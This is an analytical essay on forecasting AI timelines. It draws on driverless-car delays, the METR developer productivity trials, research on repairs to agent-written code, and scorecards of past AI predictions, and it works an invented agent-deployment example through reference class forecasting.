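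Regulation has delayed driverless cars more in some places than in others. California was expected to allow tests without a driver in June 2018 at the earliest, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, but Waymo launched first in Arizona, where the rules were looser. Money.ro's *California a suspendat o cerere a Waymo de extindere a serviciilor sale* reported that a California regulator suspended Waymo's request to expand in early 2024, but the regulator approved it within weeks. The reluctance of some of the largest cities has had a bigger effect. The freeway ban is also a regulatory delay, but the regulator imposed it because the technology failed.

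**Cost** limited the service's expansion after 2020. In 2018 Waymo announced deals with Jaguar and Chrysler for up to 82,000 cars, but it was running only about 2,000 in August 2025. Its cars drive almost half their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Karpathy thought in October 2025 that there were so few cars because they didn't yet make economic sense. Software is cheap to copy, so this part of the delay shouldn't apply to most AI agents.

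The pandemic closed Waymo's Phoenix service from March to October 2020. Those seven months would account for just over a fifth of the 2.6 years by which Christiano's first forecast missed. The effect on the whole industry may have been larger, since Christiano considered the pandemic a major setback for ride-hailing.

We can't divide the delay into exact shares, because the causes affect one another. A company that can't make money buys fewer cars, drives fewer miles and discovers rare problems later. But the pandemic and the California suspension together explain well under a year of the delay. Most of the rest comes from technology, safety work and cost. Of these, only cost is clearly less of a problem for software.

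### What one case can show

One argument for longer AI forecasts is that Waymo makes the delay look too short, because it is the company that succeeded. Cruise gave up its robotaxis in December 2024, and Uber, Lyft and Apple also abandoned their projects. A forecaster who had picked one of those companies in 2016 would still be waiting for its driverless cars. Even Waymo took twelve years to get from a faultless ride to operating in ten markets, and its cars were still driving into construction sites after hundreds of millions of miles.

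That is a good argument about any particular company's promises. It is a weaker argument about when the first company will succeed, because Waymo could carry passengers whether or not Cruise was ready.

People who prefer a small correction can point out that the delay in driverless cars looks much smaller when compared with a forecast that gave a probability. Christiano, who thought he had been too optimistic, missed by a factor of 1.4, and the skeptics he bet against were right. The delay seems enormous mainly to people who took Musk's dates seriously or thought a good ride meant a finished product. Driving may also be an unusually hard case, if Christiano is right that most jobs leave more time to check and retry.

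I find the second argument more convincing about the size of the correction, and the first more convincing about demonstrations.

A faultless ride in 2014 was poor evidence that a driverless car service would follow within a year or two. Similarly, an impressive AI agent is poor evidence that deployment will soon follow in any field where a rare mistake does serious harm. But the driverless car forecasts don't show whether it is better to multiply the forecast time or add years to it. Multiplying the time in Christiano's first forecast by 1.4 or adding 2.6 years would correct it equally well, and his second forecast needed no correction.

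## Whether AI shortens the finishing work

People debugged and tested the late software projects and sat behind the wheel of Waymo's test cars. If AI takes over most of that work, past delays will be a poor guide to future ones.

### Two predictions

In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka hosted, Kokotajlo argued that by the time an AI system could do a remote engineer's job, fixing a new product's faults would be "largely automatable". He thought AI labs would benefit first, because a tool for colleagues needs less polish than a consumer product. He guessed that algorithmic progress at OpenAI could go about ten times faster with such systems.

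Cotra agreed that the labs would have AI engineers well before the rest of the economy, but she thought a tenfold speedup was harder to reach than he did. She expected the first system that seemed to do an engineer's work to fall short of that speedup. The full gain would come only after the labs had done the finishing work of fitting the systems into their work and changing the work to suit them.

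The software engineer Addy Osmani describes nearly the opposite situation in *The 70% Problem*. He says AI coding tools write a working first draft in seconds, which gets a programmer 70% of the way. The other 30% includes fixing faults that appear only under heavy use, closing security holes in plausible-looking code, and connecting the new code to the rest of the system. Osmani thinks this part takes longer than the first 70% and needs judgment that AI can't reliably supply. His percentages, like Cargill's, are not measurements.

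Osmani and Kokotajlo could both be right, since Osmani is describing existing tools and Kokotajlo was predicting what much better ones would do. If a current AI tool leaves the last 30% of the work to people, that is only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's prediction. The evidence would be stronger if the finishing work kept taking the same amount of time while the tools improved.

### What faster building is worth

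Suppose a project takes ten months, six for building and four for finishing. If AI makes building ten times faster and leaves finishing unchanged, the project takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 months. Total time falls by 54%, and finishing grows from 40% of the total to 87%. Even if building took no time, the project would take four months.

| Building | Finishing | Total | Finishing as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
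| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 40% |
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 4.6 months | 87% |
| 10 times faster | 25% longer | 5.6 months | 89% |
| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 2.6 months | 77% |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 1 month | 40% |

Faster building can also raise the overrun ratio. Suppose the finishing work takes eight months instead of the planned four. Without AI, the project takes 14 months against a plan of ten, a ratio of 1.4. With fast building, it takes 8.6 months against a plan of 4.6, a ratio of about 1.9. The project is four months late either way. Multiplying the new plan by the old ratio would give a forecast of 6.4 months, more than two months too short, while adding the usual four months would give the right forecast. So if AI speeds up only the building, forecasters should add a fixed correction rather than use a multiplier taken from older projects.

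### METR's trial

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of AI's effect on programmers' speed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the tasks, the researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

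The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts a 38% reduction.

The developers' predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a decent idea of which tasks would take longest. They misjudged only how the tool affected their speed, and using it for weeks didn't correct the mistake. This is a reason to doubt lab employees' impressions of how much AI speeds up their lab, and Kokotajlo's tenfold figure was a guess about a tool that didn't yet exist.

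Developers spent some of the extra time finishing the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. But reviewing and cleaning took only 9% of their time, or about 11 minutes of a task that grew from 100 minutes to 119, so it can't account for the whole 19-minute slowdown. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers.

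In early results from METR, agents working alone on tasks from several of the same projects often got the main function right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Osmani's account fits these results well.

The trial was a hard test for AI, however, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict reviewers, and the developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects, and that better models might soon do the same on old ones like these.

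### Stronger models

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

Both savings are probably underestimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did join withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. A developer might have nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours alone but two with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial finds no saving. Over all ten, AI cuts the time from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. METR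 thinks developers probably got faster, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys produce much larger estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the median answer was that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building unnecessary dashboards. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

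Records of finished code suggest that building has sped up, though by widely varying amounts. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. Those who started using command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and it becomes part of the program when merged.) This figure is an estimate, because the engineers chose for themselves whether to use the agents, and it covers only what the agents added to the AI tools they already had.

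At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute this. The bottleneck calculation gives a similar figure. If building is 60% of the work and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job goes 2.1 times as fast. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025. If it is worse, some of the time saved on building will be spent later on repairs.

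### Who repairs the agents' code

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed thousands of merged pull requests in popular open-source projects. Within 30 days, 3.7% of AI agents' changes needed a repair, compared with 2.3% of people's. In comparisons within the same project, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

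But the agent that wrote the original change also opened 70% of the repairs to agents' code, while people opened 27%. People opened 89% of the repairs to human code. In the period above, about 37 of every 1,000 merged agent changes needed repairs, compared with about 23 of every 1,000 human changes. If those shares also hold for that period, people did about 10 of the repairs to the agents' changes and 21 of the repairs to the human changes, so they had about half as many repairs to do per agent change even though agents' code needed repairs more often.

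This is some of the best evidence for Kokotajlo's prediction, and it comes from fairly old agents, since the changes date from December 2024 to July 2025. The data leave out the work of noticing a fault and telling the agent to fix it, which a person may have done. They also count repairs per change. If a team uses agents to merge three times as many changes, its people end up with more repairs than before.

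Something similar may be happening in companies. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. More code could explain the rise in bugs per developer, but not the rise in incidents per pull request, which suggests that each change had become riskier.

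The gains in output can also fade while problems in the code remain. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which projects that adopted Cursor added 281% more lines of code in the first month but no more than usual by the third. Automatic warnings about the code rose by 30% and its complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted.

People may also be worse at finishing code they didn't write. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) reports a newer randomized trial in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less well. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group did only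 slightly better. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

The slower finishing in the table is therefore a real possibility wherever agents build and people finish. The slowdown matters less if an agent can do the extension too. The students' agent also ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model well behind those of late 2026.

One way to shorten the finishing work is to stop having people review the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now replace human reviewers, partly because their scores on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. The later scores come from a selected subset of the problems, which somewhat exaggerates the rise. More importantly, SWE-bench accepts any repair that passes the project's tests, even if it has problems the tests miss, which reviewers are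 there to catch.

Open-source projects have partly made this choice already. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. Skipping review saves time before release, but it may cause some of the 30-day repairs.

### Which finishing work AI can take over

Agents can already do many repairs from start to finish. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that in 76% of the repairs that agents opened, agents also wrote every commit (a saved set of changes). However, within a project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a repair later.

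Kokotajlo's prediction looks strongest for finishing work that a program can check, such as repairing a failed test. It looks weaker where someone has to decide what the product should do, or where evidence takes time to collect. *The Kitchen Loop* argues that once agents write code quickly, the bottleneck becomes specifying what the code should do and verifying that it does. An agent might fix a fault in minutes, but the company may still need to run thousands of tasks without trouble to show that the system is reliable.

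A forecaster can treat the two kinds of finishing work separately. Suppose that, of the four finishing months in the example, three are debugging and one is a customer trial that can't be shortened. Making both building and debugging ten times faster then leaves 0.6 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.9 months, more than half of which is the trial. If the trial reveals a serious fault and has to be repeated, the project takes almost three months, even if the agent fixes the fault immediately.

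## Whether past AI forecasts came true late or early

Many past AI forecasts turned out to be too late, although most would have been too early if AI ran late the way software projects do. This varies with what people were forecasting. Predictions of what AI could do and how much money it would earn have a very different record from predictions that it would take over somebody's job.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

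In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from a panel that Todd had joined in August 2025. He compared the forecasts of AI experts, the public, company leaders and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

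| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

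Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's, so most forecasters underestimated the results by even more. Most also underestimated AI's use at work. They expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by a steady amount, when their growth was closer to exponential. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months will be 12% two years later if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 64% if it keeps doubling.

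Both are mistakes in extending a trend. Kokotajlo argued that trend forecasts don't need lengthening, and these needed shortening.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

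The timing of Todd's review somewhat favors his conclusion, because anyone who scores forecasts before their deadlines will find the underestimates first. A forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 is clearly too low as soon as a model scores 33%, but nobody can call a forecast too high until the year is over. Todd mentions that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may still prove too high. But the timing of the review can't explain a miss of more than 27 years.

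Forecasts whose deadlines have passed look more balanced. A survey in December 2024 asked people to predict results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that they were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, the selected set of bug reports mentioned earlier. The leading companies earned about twice what forecasters had predicted. Cotra, who took part, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue.

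Expertise may also matter less than Todd's ranking suggests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but neither beat simple algorithms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

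### The 2023 dialogue three years later

In November 2023, Erdil described his median scenario in enough detail to check. He thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in five years, and that individual labs might be earning about $30 billion a year in ten years.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, after 20 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a year) at about $20 billion in 2025, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion in September 2026. So at least one lab passed $30 billion within the first three of Erdil's ten years.

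In a comment under *AI Timelines* in early 2025, Erdil cut his median forecast for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He said that AI's mathematical ability and revenue were growing two or three times as fast as he had expected. But AI's ability to act on its own and stay coherent over a long task had improved at about the rate he expected, so he didn't shorten his whole forecast by the same factor. This was reasonable, because an agent needs those abilities if nobody is going to check its work.

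Kokotajlo gave an even chance that AI systems would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs within four years, a period that ends in late 2027. They can't as of December 2026, but it is too early to score his median forecast.

During the dialogue, the three participants also gave their probabilities of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by 2027. Kokotajlo said 50%, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. If AGI arrives by then, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome more than eight times the probability that Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome less than twice the probability that Kokotajlo did, 94% compared with 50%. AGI's arrival by 2027 would therefore count much more against Erdil's forecast than its absence would count against Kokotajlo's. The participants also never agreed on what AGI meant, so they could end up arguing about whether it had arrived.

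Kokotajlo's six-stage thought experiment ended with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026, which didn't happen. An earlier stage, which is easier to date, had people at the labs claiming by the third quarter of 2025 that AI had roughly doubled researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speedup in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026, so it probably passed 2 around the start of 2026. Kokotajlo's own estimate, which allows for exaggeration, was still 2 in August. That stage therefore came between a few months and a year late.

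### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, contains many more numbers to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it in February 2026 by comparing how fast each measure changed in reality with how fast it changed in the scenario. A pace of 50% means that one year of change in the scenario would take two years in reality.

Overall, the measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, the group raised this figure to about 75% in July and 70% to 90% in August. At 75%, something the scenario puts three years away would take four.

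OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 72% to only 74.5% by the middle of the year, when the scenario had predicted 85%. The speedup that AI gave to AI research was well behind. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, explained that it had written it before METR's trial of programmers came out. After seeing the result, the group decided that its starting figure for early 2025 had been too high.

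The scenario correctly predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, and that the agents would be unreliable and struggle to find users. OpenAI released an agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it. The forecasters were too optimistic about the speed of progress, but they expected a gap between the demonstration and a dependable product.

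Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have also moved their dates both later and earlier. Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work went from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025, after corrections to the group's model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. That is a fairly good definition of readiness because it depends on what a company would rely on, not on a test score.

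### Benchmarks and real work in the models

In the model behind *AI 2027*, the forecast date depended partly on how large the group thought the gap between benchmarks and real work was. The group's next model relied on METR's time horizon, so any allowance for the gap was in the choice of how long a horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) called this a huge weakness, because it wasn't clear that any finite horizon would be long enough.

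They now give the most weight to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. People measure uplift on real work, so it should already reflect the time programmers lose to AI's mistakes. The full model also has a setting for something close to a last stretch, which controls whether the hardest coding tasks form a long tail that AI can't do until well after it can do most of the others.

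In the simplest version of the model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If it needs an uplift of 32 instead, it would arrive less than four months later.

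The forecast depends much more on the current uplift, meaning how much AI helps programmers today, which METR has found hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered an uplift of 1.04 to be something like a lower bound, and the same calculation starting from there gives spring 2030.

Lifland also adds time for problems that the models leave out. In 2025, when the model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, his own median was 2030. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he was glad he had added the time, and he did so again in August, though by less. Halstead instead lowered a probability, cutting the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unknown obstacles.

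The next big surprise was that progress was faster than forecast. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a speedup of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

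The whole group now expects that in 2027 a company could have AI researchers good enough to replace its entire human research staff, if nobody deliberately slows development. Its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That is roughly the same as Kokotajlo's initial forecast in 2023.

Within about 18 months, Lifland moved one forecast date later by four years and then earlier by several. This is a good example of what Kokotajlo meant in 2023 when he warned against allowing only for obstacles. It also shows that forecasters' revisions can be large compared with the three years that the participants in the dialogue were arguing about adding.

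Other people disagree about how much to change their forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam thinks the forecasters should look at real work instead, where OpenAI's agents, measured at an 80% success rate, have improved much more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. He and the forecasters could both be right, because AI can speed up research a lot while a person still checks most of what it does.

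### Forecasts that came true late, or haven't yet

Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists is probably the best-known AI forecast to run late. He expected the profession to be gone within five years because computers would read scans better than people, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site Townhall. The article cites a projection that the number of radiologists will instead grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

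In June 2026 Hinton called the prediction "way early". He explained that cheaper readings lead hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist, only interpreted scans and never talked to people.

The first reason may explain less than it seems to. Suppose a scan costs $150, including $60 for the radiologist's time, and AI halves that time. The price can fall to $120, but that 20% cut would have to double the number of scans to keep the same radiologists busy. That could happen where a shortage of radiologists had been limiting the number of scans, but elsewhere the second reason probably matters more.

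Hinton made several forecasts at once. He predicted that computers would get good at reading scans, and he now counts about a hundred federally approved AI systems that do this. He also predicted that hospitals would trust the systems to work without a radiologist, and he assumed that reading scans was the whole job. Someone who doubled his five years would have predicted the end of the profession in 2026 and still been wrong, because no multiplier can correct a mistaken idea of what the job is.

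Company forecasts have also run late. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The anonymous blog post *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (Intelligibberish, 2026) found that this hadn't happened by September 2025. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so the forecast was much closer to correct for his own industry than for programmers in general.

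Todd's rule for company leaders is that a forecast of six months means six to 18 months, which implies an overrun ratio between 1 and 3. A ratio of 3 would be terrible for a software project. Todd can still call these leaders only a little too optimistic because their forecasts were short, so even a ratio of 3 made them wrong by only a year.

### Which forecasts people remember and score

A list of famous misses can't show whether forecasters usually predict dates that are too early. Suppose 100 people each make a different prediction and correctly give it an 80% chance of coming true. About 20 of the predictions will fail, and a writer who lists only those 20 could make the whole group look foolish.

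People remember hits selectively too. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, with some exceptions. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the US to limit chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. Kokotajlo became well known partly because the scenario did so well, so it is not a random sample of AI forecasts.

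Many forecasts are too vague to score. Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this mostly false, but we can learn very little about how well calibrated Musk is from one failed forecast that he qualified with "probably".

A stated probability helps, but marking a forecast true or false can still mislead because it doesn't show how far off the date was. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI announced its solution about nine months after that deadline, so McLau's forecast was less than a year too early, while the median researcher's forecast in the December 2024 survey was more than 27 years too late.

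Forecasters also often don't specify how reliably a system must perform a task. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* had played part of a game of chess against ChatGPT, which explained all its moves convincingly, then started making impossible ones. The commenter thought it had explaining moves "down pat", but it probably wouldn't have been good enough for someone who wanted a chess tutor. If scorers accept a single good demonstration, they will record many milestones as met years before anyone could rely on the system.

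Other forecasts can't be scored yet. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and only 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). The AI Futures Project's current forecasts are also hard to score because they assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. If governments or labs slow development, a late result won't prove the forecasts wrong.

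### Where deployment lags

Put in terms of overrun ratios, the forecasts fall on both sides of 1.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (researchers, 2024) | About 29 years | 1.8 years, to OpenAI's announcement | 0.06 |
| AI wins olympiad gold (Erdil, 2023) | 5 years | 1.7 years | 0.3 |
| A lab earns $30 billion a year (Erdil, 2023) | 10 years | Under 3 years | Under 0.3 |
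| Measured predictions in *AI 2027* (2025) | Various | Various | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| AI replaces radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 2 |

These cases are hand-picked, and Erdil's were parts of a deliberately slow scenario, so their average ratio would be meaningless. But they are consistent with the larger set that Todd scored. Forecasts of capability have mostly predicted dates that were too late or, over a single year, been about right. Adding time for overruns would have made many of them less accurate.

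Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, says people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, but he asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Most of the people Todd scored didn't expect large effects on employment or output by now, so the absence of such effects doesn't mean their forecasts failed.

Deployment, like capability, has sometimes come earlier than forecast. Revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI both exceeded forecasts, and both require people to use the systems. An agent that fails a quarter of the time can still be worth paying for if a programmer reads every change. The late forecasts mostly required AI to replace somebody or act without supervision. Examples are the replacement of radiologists that Hinton predicted, driverless cars, and the agent that Cotra hoped would book her flights.

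There are only a few such cases, and some are still unresolved, so they don't establish how long the lag is or whether it grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. Hinton's five-year forecast is already more than five years late, while Cotra's forecast for the assistant she wanted was much shorter and missed by less.

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much a missing product should affect later forecasts. In early 2025 Cotra said that if she had got the personal assistant she expected, along with the faster progress on tests, her timelines would have been as short as his. Kokotajlo had never expected useful assistants much more than a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence in 2024 hardly changed his forecast. If he is right about the order of events, products could keep arriving late until shortly before AI can do almost everything.

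## One deployment forecast worked under each view

The competing corrections are easier to compare when a forecaster applies them all to the same case. A forecaster who wants to multiply a planned schedule by a ratio can get that ratio from finished projects, using a standard procedure called *reference class forecasting*.

### Reading an uplift from past projects

The forecaster first chooses a set of finished projects similar to the new one and lists their overrun ratios from smallest to largest. The forecaster then chooses the desired probability of meeting the new date and finds the ratio that the same share of the projects stayed within. The percentage this ratio adds to the plan is the *uplift*.

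Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) presented the first practical use of the method, to estimate the costs of large transport projects. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian dam, says 20 to 30 past projects are usually enough to start with.

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) applied the method to a planned Swiss repository. Of 200 nuclear projects, half finished no more than 40% late and 80% finished no more than 104% late. A project planned to take ten years therefore needs 14 years for an even chance of finishing on time, and a little over 20 years for an 80% chance. Forecasters don't have to guess what will go wrong, because the recorded overruns already include any delays from causes such as lawsuits.

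The choice of comparison projects can determine the forecast, though. A planner could compare a nuclear waste repository with new nuclear power plants, because it is a nuclear project, or with mines more than 300 meters deep, because it is a deep excavation. The median cost overrun was 68% for the power plants and 0% for the mines, so a planner who chose the mines would have added nothing to the budget. The choice made little difference to the schedule, because the median delay was 40% for the power plants and 50% for the mines.

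Supporters of the method admit that it requires judgment. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that finding the right class takes "both art and science". *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says the method doesn't apply to a radically different design.

### Whether looking back helps

People often have the relevant history and don't use it. Kahneman and Tversky described a team writing a school textbook whose members expected to finish in 18 months to three years. One of them already knew that most similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken five to nine years, but he didn't mention it until the leader asked.

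Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, tested whether reminding teams of past estimation errors is enough to correct over-confidence. Nineteen teams at a Norwegian software company estimated the same web project and gave a minimum and maximum they were "almost sure" would contain the actual effort. Nine teams first had to write down how far similar projects had missed their estimates.

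The reminder mostly changed the minimum, which averaged 88% of the best estimate in the teams that looked back and 71% in the others. The maximum was about the same, at 146% and 150%. One team recalled that 45% of similar projects had taken more than double the estimated effort, then set its maximum at 120%. A software professional in a related study said that giving a very wide range feels like admitting incompetence.

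In *Identification and management of IT-projects with high risk of cost overrun*, Jørgensen compared the reminded teams' ranges with the errors of four companies that built the system, and still judged those teams more realistic overall. The history helped, but most of the teams didn't follow it where it was most unpleasant. Reference class forecasting avoids this problem only if the forecaster applies the uplift unchanged.

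Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* reports another experiment, in which seven teams estimated two of their company's projects, one just finished and the other a few weeks from completion. For each project, some teams compared the whole project with past ones, while the others added up estimates for its activities. The whole-project estimates were off by an average of 45% and 55% on the two projects, and the summed estimates by 23% and 31%. Whole-project estimates were very accurate when a team remembered a closely matching project and poor otherwise.

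This is a harder test than correcting a plan, because the teams had to come up with the hours themselves. But it is discouraging for AI forecasters, who have few closely similar cases to remember.

### An invented agent

In this invented case, an agent in January 2027 succeeds half the time at an office task that takes a skilled person eight hours. Its developers plan to make it dependable in 24 months, by January 2029. Users need 99% success before they will stop checking its work.

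The starting point is plausible. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026, and the invented agent does somewhat better at its own job.

### Correcting the plan

The natural reference class would be other AI agents, but developers rarely publish their plans, and the two late products described earlier fall far short of twenty. The forecaster therefore has to use a different class.

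Ordinary IT projects are one option. McKinsey found that 53% finished late, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues' curve describes how late such projects run. Together they give a rough formula for the overrun ratio that a project has a chance *c* of exceeding:

ratio = 1.08 × (0.53 / *c*)^(1/2.3).

For an even chance of meeting the date, *c* is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.11, which turns 24 months into 27. For an 80% chance, *c* is 0.2 and the ratio is 1.65, which gives 40 months.

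The forecast could also use the history that the nine Norwegian teams wrote down. Averaging across the teams and interpolating between the bands they filled in gives a median overrun of about 35%, close to the 30% that Jørgensen and Gruschke call typical in *The Impact of Lessons-Learned Sessions on Effort Estimation and Uncertainty Assessments*. These figures are for effort, so applying them to a schedule assumes that the team stays the same size.

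| Reference class | Even chance | 80% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
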